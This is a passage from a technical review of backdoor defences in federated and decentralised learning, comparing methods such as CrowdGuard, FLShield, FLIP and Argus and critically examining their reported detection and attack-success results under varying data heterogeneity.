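Each participant's enclave runs every model in the round on that participant's images. For each layer, it measures how far a model's outputs are from those of the shared model that everyone started with, using both an angle and a straight-line distance. It divides each measurement by the same measurement for the participant's own model, subtracts one and squares the result, keeping the sign. If the participant's own model is at a distance of 0.20, a model at 0.21 deviates from it by 5% and scores 0.0025, while a model at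 0.30 deviates by 50% and scores 0.25. Squaring therefore turns a tenfold difference in deviation into a hundredfold difference in score.

The enclave averages these scores by class and reduces them to a single number per model. If no model is malicious, the numbers above the median should be spread in the same way as those below it. If statistical tests show that the two sides differ, the enclave splits the models into two groups, marks the smaller group as malicious and tests the rest again, repeating this until the two sides match.

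The participant sends the server only a ballot, a list with one yes or no for each model, and not the layer outputs. The server sorts the ballots into two groups by similarity, drops the smaller group, and adopts the most common ballot among the rest. Rieger and colleagues chose this over a separate majority vote on each model because, if 49% of participants vote to accept every malicious model, one honest participant's mistaken vote can let a malicious model through.

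A participant that lacks a class has no scores for it. For example, a participant whose data contains only horses compares the models on horses, and its ballot has the same form as everyone else's. In the most uneven test, each of ten participants held a single class that nobody else had, and four of the ten were attackers. Other tests gave each participant a main class, whose share of that participant's data ranged from no more than any other class to all of it.

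The paper's abstract claims that CrowdGuard identified 100% of malicious and 100% of honest models in a range of scenarios. The detailed results agree except in the first round of training from random parameters, where CrowdGuard rejected every model according to the results table but accepted every model according to the text. Either result is a failure, although according to the text the backdoor had no effect in that round and detection was perfect from the next one.

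Three features of the tests make the perfect scores less impressive than they look:

- The comparison with other defences covers a single round with 11 honest models and 9 malicious ones. A method that wrongly rejects 6% of honest models would get all 11 right about half the time.
- A validator stops rejecting once it has marked about half of the models. Rieger and colleagues added this limit to prevent false alarms in a few experiments. With 9 attackers among 20 models, a validator that has found all the attackers has almost no room left to reject an honest one.
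- The rates describe the server's final decision, so they don't show how often individual participants voted wrongly.

The tests with fewer attackers are better evidence about false alarms, since the limit allows false alarms in those tests. CrowdGuard still scored 100% when only 1 of 20 models was malicious. It also rejected nobody in a test with 20 honest participants, 40% of whom shared a main class. All of these results come from CrowdGuard's designers.

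### FLShield: scoring each class separately

In FLShield, the server sends participants blends of the updates rather than the individual models or the shared average. By default, each blend is 25% one participant's update and 75% a weighted average of the rest, in which updates that point in a similar direction count for more and those that point the opposite way are excluded. Blending makes it harder for a validator to reconstruct anyone's training images and makes up for gaps in a single participant's data. Kabir and colleagues found that the defence failed without blending. In a second version for larger systems, the server sorts the updates into groups and averages each group.

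A validator returns one number per class for each blend. For class $c$, it takes its own images $D_c$ of that class and computes the average improvement over the previous shared model $G$:

$$\text{score}_c = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x\in D_c}\big[\ell(G(x),c)-\ell(E(x),c)\big]$$

Here $E$ is the blend and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, so a positive score means the blend does better on that class. The server discards reports unlike the others, averages the remaining ones and ranks each blend by its lowest class score. It then keeps the updates used in the highest-ranked half of the blends, scales down any that are too long and averages them.

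If a validator has too few images of a class, it leaves that score blank, and the server estimates it from the other reports. Scoring by class should also make honest validators agree whatever mix of data they hold. Kabir and colleagues tested this on small pictures of clothing, with half of each participant's images from one main class. Reports differed by 0.0126 on average between validators with the same main class, and by 0.0128 between validators with different main classes. Every participant also had images of the other classes, so this test is weak evidence about validators who lack a class entirely. In a separate test that deleted scores at random, most ways of estimating them worked well, even a simple average.

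Most tests assumed that 40% of participants were malicious. On CIFAR-10, FLShield reduced the success rate of a backdoor whose trigger was divided among several attackers from 66.3% to 1.7%. The image tests that varied data heterogeneity used a different attack, in which attackers relabel all images of one class, so the evidence on backdoors with uneven data comes from a set of loan records. On those records, the version that blends individual updates did worse than the oracle, while the version that averages groups matched it.

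Keeping half the blends builds false positives into the method. In a round with 25 participants and ten attackers, the server keeps 13 updates, so even a perfect ranking rejects 2 of the 15 honest ones, or 13.3%. Kabir and colleagues report the same rate for the version that blends individual updates. With no attackers, the server would reject about half of the honest updates in every round. Because it ranks by the lowest class score, it would more often reject participants whose training made the model worse at some class, likely including the horse-heavy node, which has no airplanes to train on. Kabir and colleagues note that FLShield also removes honest updates that generalise poorly, and they credit this for the cases where it beat the oracle.

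Malicious validators can send false scores, so the server needs to search for unusual reports. In one test, it caught 100% of malicious updates with this search and only 10% without it. In the strongest attack, the attackers knew the method and altered their true scores as little as possible. This lowered the detection rate to 90% in one of four settings and did not change it in the other three.

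### FLIP: training against triggers instead of judging anyone

In *FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022), participants also recover triggers, but they use them for training rather than as evidence. Each honest participant searches for patterns that change how the shared model classifies its own images. It stamps these patterns on the images, keeps the correct labels and trains on the stamped and unstamped images together. For example, an image of a truck with the recovered patch in the corner is still labelled as a truck. The server averages all the updates, including the attackers', and the honest training counteracts the poisoned training. The finished model can also reject inputs when its confidence is below a threshold.

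In Argus, a false trigger can lead a node to reject an honest neighbour, whereas in FLIP the participant spends training time teaching the model to ignore a pattern nobody planted. If the pattern works only because a skewed model is biased towards predicting "horse", this training may even correct the bias.

Participants that lack some classes run part of the search. For a pair of classes such as truck and horse, a participant with more than five images of each searches for a change that turns trucks into horses and for one that turns horses into trucks. A participant with horses but no trucks can search only for the second.

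The tests used α = 0.5 and ten participants per round, four of them attackers. The table shows the results when attackers took part in every round after the model had converged.

| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, FLIP | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 1.9% | 98.7% | 96.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100.0% | 17.7% | 80.4% | 73.0% |
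| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 22.9% | 77.8% | 71.3% |

FLIP lowers accuracy by about seven points on the two harder datasets, and roughly a fifth of the attacks still succeed. Most of the nine other defences in the comparison did far worse. Krum had a lower attack success rate on CIFAR-10, 18.8%, but its accuracy was only 40.3%. When each attacker took part in only one round, seven of the nine blocked the attack better than FLIP on CIFAR-10, so its advantage is against persistent attackers. The paper proves, for a single-layer model with one honest participant and one attacker, that FLIP reduces attack success if the recovered trigger is close enough to the real one.

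### What a witness returns

The methods give the server, or the asking node in Argus, different kinds of evidence:

| Method | Model the witness examines | What the witness returns | What can be rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaFFLe | The new shared model | One vote | The whole round |
| CrowdGuard | Every participant's model | One vote per model | Individual updates |
| FLShield | Blends of updates | One score per class for each blend | Individual updates, about half each round |
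| Argus | The model a neighbour sent | The trigger it recovered | Individual updates |
| FLIP | The shared model | Only its own newly trained model | Nothing |

In a round with ten models and ten classes, a BaFFLe witness returns 1 bit, a CrowdGuard witness returns 10 bits, and an FLShield witness returns up to 100 numbers. An Argus witness returns 3,072 numbers for a single CIFAR-10 model.

A vote records that a witness objects to a model but not why. Suppose one witness rejects H's model because it classifies trucks as horses, and another because it performs poorly on birds. The server receives two votes for rejection, the same as if both witnesses had found a trigger patch in the corner.

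Honest witnesses' mistakes can share a cause. Suppose ten honest witnesses vote on an honest model and the server rejects it if at least five object. If each witness independently has a 20% chance of objecting wrongly, the server rejects the model about 3% of the time. But all ten examine the same model, which contains H's lean towards "horse". If that lean raises each witness's chance of objecting wrongly to 60%, the server rejects H's model 83% of the time. Asking 20 witnesses and requiring ten objections raises this to 87%, so adding witnesses does not correct an error that most of them share.

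When witnesses report the trigger patterns they recover, an objection counts only if two witnesses found similar patterns. Biswas and colleagues set their threshold so that unrelated triggers match about 1% of the time. If all ten witnesses flag H's model but recover unrelated patterns, a given witness has about a 9% chance of matching at least one of the other nine, and about a one-in-a-million chance of matching four. These odds did not hold on FEMNIST, where false triggers matched far more than 1% of the time. Patterns are also harder to fake than votes, because a lying witness has to guess what an honest one found.

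FLShield's server averages the witnesses' reports for each class, then looks for the lowest score. Suppose witness A reports −0.30 for cats and +0.05 for deer, and witness B reports the reverse. Both classes then average −0.125. If both witnesses had reported −0.30 for cats, the average for cats would be −0.30. The averages can therefore show whether two witnesses report damage to the same class, but not whether a backdoor or skewed data caused it.

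Votes and scores have an advantage over patterns because they don't require a trigger that a search can recover. Argus does not cover semantic backdoors, such as cars in front of striped backgrounds, but BaFFLe's CIFAR-10 tests and CrowdGuard's default tests used them. FLShield reduced the success rate of a semantic backdoor on CIFAR-10 from 100% to zero.

### What a server adds, and the trust it requires

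CrowdGuard and FLShield both rely on a server that sees all the updates in a round. CrowdGuard compares the models above the median with those below it. That works with 20 models, but a node with three neighbours in a decentralised network has only four, including its own, which leaves two on each side. FLShield likewise needs enough reports to tell which are unusual. BaFFLe needs a history of shared models, but each node in a decentralised network has a different model after every round.

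The server can also choose witnesses at random, so an attacker cannot arrange to be judged by its accomplices. Suppose 20 of 100 participants are malicious and the server draws ten witnesses. The chance that six or more are malicious is about 0.4%. The server draws new witnesses each round, whereas in a fixed network an attacker whose neighbours are mostly accomplices keeps that advantage throughout. Random choice doesn't help much when there are many attackers. With 40 malicious participants, that chance rises to about 15% in every round. CrowdGuard avoids this risk by using everyone in the round as a witness, but it assumes that fewer than half of them are malicious.

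Participants have to trust whoever runs these checks, because a dishonest server could pick accomplices as witnesses, miscount their votes or reject a participant for no reason. Kabir and colleagues assume an honest server, which by default sees every update before combining them, though they also describe an encrypted version that protects the updates from a server that tries to inspect them. In BaFFLe, secure aggregation can hide individual updates from the server, but participants still rely on the server to count the votes. In Lee and colleagues' DeTrigger, the server looks for triggers itself, so it needs no witnesses but must have its own clean images.

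CrowdGuard shifts much of this trust from the server to the hardware. The server's code also runs in an enclave, and participants check that it is the agreed code before they send their models. Rieger and colleagues assume that the enclaves are secure and exclude attacks that extract data from them, although they cite several. An enclave can't guarantee an honest vote, because a malicious participant can feed it manipulated images. The server therefore still has to filter the votes.

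## How detection changes as heterogeneity grows

Biswas and colleagues ran their standard test on CIFAR-10 at three levels of heterogeneity, keeping the network, the two attackers and the corner patch the same. No other experiment varies heterogeneity for the neighbour check, so most evidence about its limits comes from these runs.

### Three levels on CIFAR-10

The test compares Argus with three other defences. Multi-Krum, which drops the most distant update at each node, has some advantage here because the number of updates to drop is set using information a real node would not have: the largest number of attackers near any node.

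BaDFL comes from work on decentralised training, but its designers tested it only against attackers who try to ruin accuracy. After each round of local training, it uses recent weight changes to estimate the loss curvature for each parameter, then corrects the node's own weights with that estimate. Syros and colleagues use clipping, which shrinks large updates, and neither method rejects any participants.

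The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate in per cent, as the mean and spread over three seeds.

| Defence | Accuracy, α = ∞ | Attack, α = ∞ | Accuracy, α = 0.5 | Attack, α = 0.5 | Accuracy, α = 0.25 | Attack, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 66.6 ± 0.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 54.7 ± 0.8 | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 48.4 ± 1.3 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
| No defence | 57.7 ± 0.6 | over 70 | 43.2 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 4.7 | 35.3 ± 2.2 | 78.0 ± 6.2 |
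| BaDFL | 53.0 ± 0.8 | 52.7 ± 1.3 | 37.4 ± 1.2 | 45.7 ± 5.4 | 30.4 ± 2.1 | 50.4 ± 5.2 |
| Clipping | 58.8 ± 0.8 | 32.9 ± 0.3 | 38.4 ± 0.7 | 24.9 ± 12.2 | 31.0 ± 2.0 | 29.3 ± 8.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 65.0 ± 0.2 | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 47.4 ± 0.5 | 15.1 ± 11.0 | 41.5 ± 3.5 | 17.8 ± 8.5 |
| Argus | 65.0 ± 0.4 | 1.6 ± 0.1 | 53.3 ± 1.0 | 1.7 ± 1.0 | 45.6 ± 2.7 | 6.9 ± 3.2 |

Heterogeneity lowers accuracy even when no attack gets through. The oracle's accuracy falls 18 points between identical data and α = 0.25, so a fair evaluation compares each defence with the oracle at the same α.

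BaDFL and clipping are weak defences at every level of heterogeneity. When data is uneven, the network is less accurate with either one than with no defence. These results give little evidence of how well BaDFL serves its original purpose, because Biswas and colleagues tested their own version of it against a kind of attack it was not built for.

### Searching without witnesses

Local-only detection rejects every flagged update, so comparing against it shows what the witnesses contribute. It keeps attack success near zero at all three heterogeneity levels but rejects far too many updates.

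| | α = ∞ | α = 0.5 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All updates rejected, local-only | 43.5% | 75.7% | 82% |
| Honest updates flagged (estimate) | 34% | 72% | 79% |

The second row is calculated from the first, assuming that 6 of the 42 updates reaching honest nodes are malicious and that nodes flag all six.

Even with identical data, nodes find a false trigger in about a third of honest models, so differing data cannot be the only cause of false alarms. The low threshold and tiny validation sets probably cause many of them.

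At α = 0.25, a node with three honest neighbours accepts fewer than one of their models per round on average. Its final accuracy is about 35%, which is 13 points below the oracle's and the same as with no defence. The result is similar at α = 0.5, where local-only detection reached 45.3% in a single-seed run, compared with 45.0% without a defence and 54.2% for Argus.

Asking the witnesses lowers the rejection rate at α = 0.25 from 82% to 14%, almost the same as the oracle's 14.3%. Biswas and colleagues describe the two as on a par, but the same total can come from different mistakes. Rejecting 83% of malicious updates and 2.4% of honest ones gives 14%, as does rejecting 60% and 6.3%. On CIFAR-10 they report separate rates for malicious and honest updates only at α = 0.5, so readers can't tell which mixture produced the 14%.

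### Argus against the oracle and against Multi-Krum

Argus gets worse in absolute terms as the data become more heterogeneous. Attack success is almost the same with identical data (1.6%) as at α = 0.5 (1.7%), but it rises to 6.9% at α = 0.25. With three seeds, this 5.2-point rise has a standard error of about 2 points, so it is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Attack success at α = 0.25 is still less than a tenth of the 78% reached without a defense.

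Biswas and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from the comparison with other defences: that Argus's margin over the strongest of them widens as heterogeneity increases. In percentage points, the margin widens over only half of the range.

| | α = ∞ | α = 0.5 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, Multi-Krum minus Argus | −1.5 | 13.4 | 10.9 |
| Accuracy, Argus minus Multi-Krum | 0.0 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
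| Accuracy, oracle minus Argus | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy, oracle minus Multi-Krum | 1.6 | 7.3 | 6.9 |

With identical data, Multi-Krum does slightly better than Argus, because the honest models stay close together and distance alone is enough to identify the attackers' models. At α = 0.5, the data differ enough that the honest models spread out too, and Multi-Krum starts dropping honest neighbours by mistake. Its accuracy falls by 17.6 points, while Argus loses 11.7, about as much as the oracle.

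If anything, Argus's lead shrinks as α falls from 0.5 to 0.25, by 2.5 points in attack success and 1.8 points in accuracy.

These changes are too small for three seeds to show whether the lead is growing, constant or shrinking. Multi-Krum's attack success at α = 0.5 has a mean of 15.1% and a spread of 11.0 points, which three runs at 4%, 15% and 26% would produce. If the runs are independent, the 2.5-point change in the attack-success lead has a standard error of about 8 points, and the 1.8-point change in the accuracy lead has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

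The gain from identical data to α = 0.5 is better supported, at least for accuracy, where a change of 5.9 points with a standard error of about 0.7 is hard to attribute to chance. Attack success changes by 14.9 points over the same step, with a standard error of about 6.4, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the spread is estimated from so few runs.

All the defences used seeds 1, 2 and 3, so comparing them seed by seed might give tighter estimates. Anyone with the hardware could also run more seeds.

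### FEMNIST and TinyImageNet

The other two datasets each have a single level of heterogeneity, and neither has a run with identical data to compare it with.

| Defence | Accuracy, FEMNIST | Accuracy, TinyImageNet | Attack, FEMNIST | Attack, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 73.5 ± 0.4 | 48.2 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| No defence | 69.4 ± 0.6 | 28.3 ± 0.3 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 46.9 ± 2.7 |
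| BaDFL | 69.2 ± 0.5 | 27.1 ± 0.3 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 45.6 ± 3.1 |
| Clipping | 68.0 ± 0.5 | 20.0 ± 1.0 | 57.7 ± 2.8 | 9.4 ± 1.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 73.2 ± 0.4 | 37.3 ± 0.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Argus | 72.8 ± 0.4 | 43.3 ± 2.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

Argus and Multi-Krum both remove the backdoor completely, so only accuracy separates them. On FEMNIST their accuracy is within half a point, although Argus rejects about 30% of honest updates there. On TinyImageNet Argus leads by 6.0 points, its clearest advantage over Multi-Krum in these tests.

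Argus also has its largest accuracy gap to the oracle on TinyImageNet, at 4.9 points. No backdoor remains at the end, so the lost accuracy must have another cause. Nodes may be rejecting honest updates, or may have accepted the attackers' drifting models before excluding them. A false positive rate would help distinguish these explanations, but Biswas and colleagues don't give one for this dataset.

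Heterogeneity is mild at α = 1 on TinyImageNet. Two random images from one node share a class about 1% of the time, twice the rate for identically distributed data. At α = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the rate is 3.6 times that for identically distributed data. The TinyImageNet result therefore shows that Argus works with 200 classes, but provides little evidence about strong heterogeneity.

### Which part gives way

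Local-only detection and Argus search models for triggers in the same way, so comparing them helps locate Argus's failure at α = 0.25. A malicious update gets past local-only detection only if the node's search misses the trigger, and attack success with that method stays near zero. Argus also accepts a malicious update when the search finds the trigger but no witness confirms it. Such updates probably account for most of Argus's 6.9% attack success.

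However, local-only nodes accept so few models of any kind that an infected honest node can hardly pass the backdoor on, which also keeps attack success low.

False triggers may be preventing nodes from detecting real ones. The attacker's data are also skewed, so its model may lean towards "deer", for example, as well as carrying a patch that forces "horse". A node keeps only the pattern with the highest success rate on its validation images, and with seven or eight images, several patterns can easily tie for the highest rate. If node A keeps the patch and its witness keeps the deer pattern, the two don't match and A accepts the update.

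The timing is evidence against false triggers as the main cause of changes in attack success. The share of honest models with a false trigger more than doubles between identical data and α = 0.5, but attack success stays flat over that range. After that, the share barely rises. False triggers might still grow stronger once most models have one, but no published figure measures that.

These levels of heterogeneity are unlikely to cause a shortage of usable witnesses. With 50,000 training images and 16 nodes, each node has about 3,125. If the experiment draws each node's class shares separately, a node holds all ten classes when data is identically distributed, an average of 9.6 at α = 0.5, and 8.4 at α = 0.25. A recovered patch that works on 70% of images would pass the threshold only slightly less often on seven validation images (87% of the time) than on nine (90%).

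Slower learning of the backdoor would matter because witnesses' patterns agree poorly while the backdoor is weak. The attacker trains alone on its own skewed data. If most of its images already show horses, the model learns little from stamping the patch on them, since their label doesn't change. Without a defense, the final attack success rate is higher at α = 0.25 than at 0.5, but how quickly the network reached it is unknown.

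The remaining possible explanation is that the models are weaker overall, and the data rule out one version of it. The 6.9% comes from a planted backdoor rather than from the patch confusing a poor classifier, because the oracle's models are nearly as poor and give stamped images the target label only 0.1% of the time.

Poor models might instead be easier to backdoor. As α falls from 0.5 to 0.25, attack success rises by 5.6 points without a defence, 4.7 under BaDFL, 4.4 under clipping, 2.7 under Multi-Krum and 5.2 under Argus. These similar rises suggest that the attack itself gets stronger and that the neighbour check is not the only cause. However, most of them are smaller than the spread between seeds, and a five-point rise matters more for a defence whose attack success rate started at 1.7%.

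The similarity scores show no sign that detection breaks down. Biswas and colleagues also plotted them for identical data and for α = 0.25, and report that the threshold of 0.42 separates honest senders from attackers at every level. They scaled the two groups separately, so the plots don't show how many malicious updates fell below the threshold. They don't report the round-by-round detection rate at α = 0.25, or how often a witness found nothing and how often it found a different pattern.

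### The same step in federated learning

Defences with a central server also tend to fail somewhere between identically distributed data and α = 0.5, though this depends heavily on the dataset. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defences at both levels with 20 participants, four of them malicious. The table gives attack success rates for four of the defences, averaged over three kinds of backdoor attack.

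| Defence | CIFAR-10, identical data | CIFAR-10, α = 0.5 | CIFAR-100, identical data | CIFAR-100, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 72.7% | 81.9% | 72.8% | 76.6% |
| AlignIns | 0.3% | 60.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| FoolsGold | 0.5% | 25.9% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| Flame | 0.7% | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| FedSurrogate | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

AlignIns compares the directions and signs of updates. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5, it rejected 40% to 42% of honest updates and only 31% to 35% of malicious ones, which is worse than rejecting updates at random. On CIFAR-100, with the same α, it rejected at least 96% of the malicious ones. Heterogeneity can evidently help detection as well as hurt it. Abacha and colleagues suggest that honest updates point in more varied directions when there are more classes, so the attackers' similar updates form a visible cluster.

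Flame blocks the attacks at both levels by rejecting many updates. It discards about 32% of honest updates at α = 0.5, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls to 56.8%, compared with 69.8% without a defence.

FedSurrogate tries to keep that contribution. The server picks the five layers in which participants' updates differ most in direction and groups the participants by those layers alone. It then scores how well each participant's model agrees with the general direction of training, sums these scores over rounds, and readmits participants whose record looks honest. For those it still considers malicious, it replaces only the five layers with those of a similar trusted participant and gives the result a weight of 0.3.

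On CIFAR-10, the server still flagged 5% to 9% of honest participants, and 16.4% when the attackers poisoned only the layers that mattered most for the backdoor. Accuracy at α = 0.5 was 2.4 points below the undefended model's, compared with 0.9 points for identical data. The paper's tables don't show how much results varied across repeated runs, and they include false positive rates only for α = 0.5.

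Results for Flame also transfer poorly between papers. In the tests described earlier, Li and colleagues measured 88.5% attack success under Flame on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.3, compared with 1.8% at α = 0.5 in the other paper. The lower α could explain some of the difference, but so could the set-up. Li and colleagues had one attacker among ten sampled participants, while the other paper had four among twenty who all took part every round.

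### When the images differ in style

A Dirichlet split varies how many images of a class, such as horses, each participant has, but the images of that class look similar across participants. In *DoBlock*, Tan, Li and colleagues studied participants whose images of the same class look different from one another's. One of their datasets, Digits, combines scanned handwriting from two sources (MNIST and USPS), computer-generated digits and photographs of house numbers. Another, PACS, has paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of seven kinds of object.

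Each experiment had 20 participants, divided equally among the four styles, and 40% of each group were attackers. The attackers stamped the trigger on half of their images and attacked during the last 100 of 200 rounds. The table gives the attack success rates on Digits.

| Defence | MNIST | USPS | Generated digits | House numbers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 98.9% | 99.4% |
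| Multi-Krum | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| Flame | 98.1% | 98.3% | 99.4% | 87.7% | 95.9% |
| AlignIns | 24.1% | 43.4% | 84.9% | 96.7% | 62.3% |
| MMA | 3.1% | 25.2% | 53.9% | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| DoBlock | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.7% |

MMA, which combines several distance measures, nearly stops the attack on MNIST digits but fails on about half of the generated digits, so an average over participants doesn't show which ones remain exposed. It doesn't protect against the attack on PACS, where the attack success rate was 99.5%.

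DoBlock limits what participants share instead of judging their updates. Each participant keeps its classifier to itself and shares only a small module that adjusts an image's style, such as brightness, contrast and texture. The attacker's link between patch and label therefore stays in the attacker's own classifier. However, participants no longer learn classes from one another's classifiers, so the horse-heavy node from earlier sections would have little chance of learning to recognise airplanes.

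Tan and colleagues attribute the other defences' failures to style, but their experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The participants' class shares also differed (α = 0.5), and the share of attackers, 40%, was large. The main comparison has no matching run with only one style, and every figure comes from a single random seed.

Those failures mostly involve defences that compare updates, so they don't show how well a trigger search would work. Style differences could help the neighbour check by making witnesses' false triggers less alike. They could also hurt it, because a model trained on photographs may misclassify most sketches, and a node with only sketches to test on might then find suspicious behaviour in every model trained on photographs. FEMNIST is the only test of Argus with style differences, and its handwriting styles differ much less than photographs and sketches do.

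### Trusted data at α = 0.1

*When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026) went below the range of the Argus tests, using network security data. Ten participants trained a classifier to recognise attacks in network traffic records. In the main sweep, two of them planted a backdoor by adding a fixed amount to a few of the recorded values and labelling the altered records as harmless.

The defences rely on clean data held by the server. FLTrust gives more weight to updates that point the same way as an update trained on those data. RepGuard, which Tusar and Sazid designed, compares how participants' models process the clean data internally, keeps the most trusted models and pulls the average towards the server's own model. The table gives attack success averaged over six seeds.

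| Defence | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 92% | 98% | 98% |
| FLTrust | 86% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| RepGuard | 48% | 64% | 58% | 94% |

RepGuard worked best where the data were most uneven and did almost nothing where they were nearly identical, the reverse of the pattern for Argus. The trend isn't smooth, and the spread at α = 0.1 was 31 points for RepGuard and 15 for FLTrust. If there were no real difference between RepGuard and FLTrust, the chance of so large a gap would be 0.8% by a paired t-test and 6% by a rank-based test.

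The strength of the trigger mattered more than heterogeneity. When the trigger made a change half as large as in the sweep, RepGuard held attack success to 10%, compared with 40% with no defence. When the change was twice as large, every defence let nearly all attacks through. In a separate experiment, attack success against RepGuard fell from 49% to 12% when Tusar and Sazid gave the server the attacker's exact trigger. Argus tries to recover the trigger from the model, which may be why it does much better on images than defences that only score trust.

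Results from three seeds can change when more are added, which is a reason for caution about the CIFAR-10 sweep. In a pilot with three seeds, the attack success rate against RepGuard was 36% at α = 0.1, but it rose to 48% with six. On another dataset, RepGuard had a large and statistically significant advantage over FLTrust with three seeds that disappeared with six. The Argus comparison also uses three seeds.

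### Where nobody has tested the neighbour check

The shortage of usable witnesses would start to matter below α = 0.25. At α = 0.1, a node with 3,125 images holds about 5.8 of the ten classes on average, so it tests a "horse" trigger on about five images. A meaningless pattern that flips 30% of images passes the test 16% of the time on five images, compared with 10% on nine. A node with only horse images could not be a witness against an attacker targeting "horse", because it has no other images on which to search for the trigger.

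Adding nodes can have the same effect as lowering α. Biswas and colleagues tested networks of up to 32 nodes, all at α = 0.5. With four attackers and three neighbours per node, attack success was 1.6% and the false positive rate was 0.1%. On a ring of 32 nodes with the attackers placed apart, attack success was 3.5% and accuracy fell to 44.2%, because models travel slowly around a ring. Dividing CIFAR-10 among 1,000 nodes would leave each with 50 images, and at α = 0.25 a node would then hold between five and six classes. Real participants might each bring more data, and then adding nodes would do less harm.

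Text and tabular data need a different method. The similarity measure compares pixel positions, but the order of columns in a traffic record is arbitrary, so neighbours would have to compare which columns each trigger changes and by how much. For text, CHORUS uses refusal scores and shared refusal texts instead of patterns. Nobody has tested the trigger comparison itself on either kind of data.
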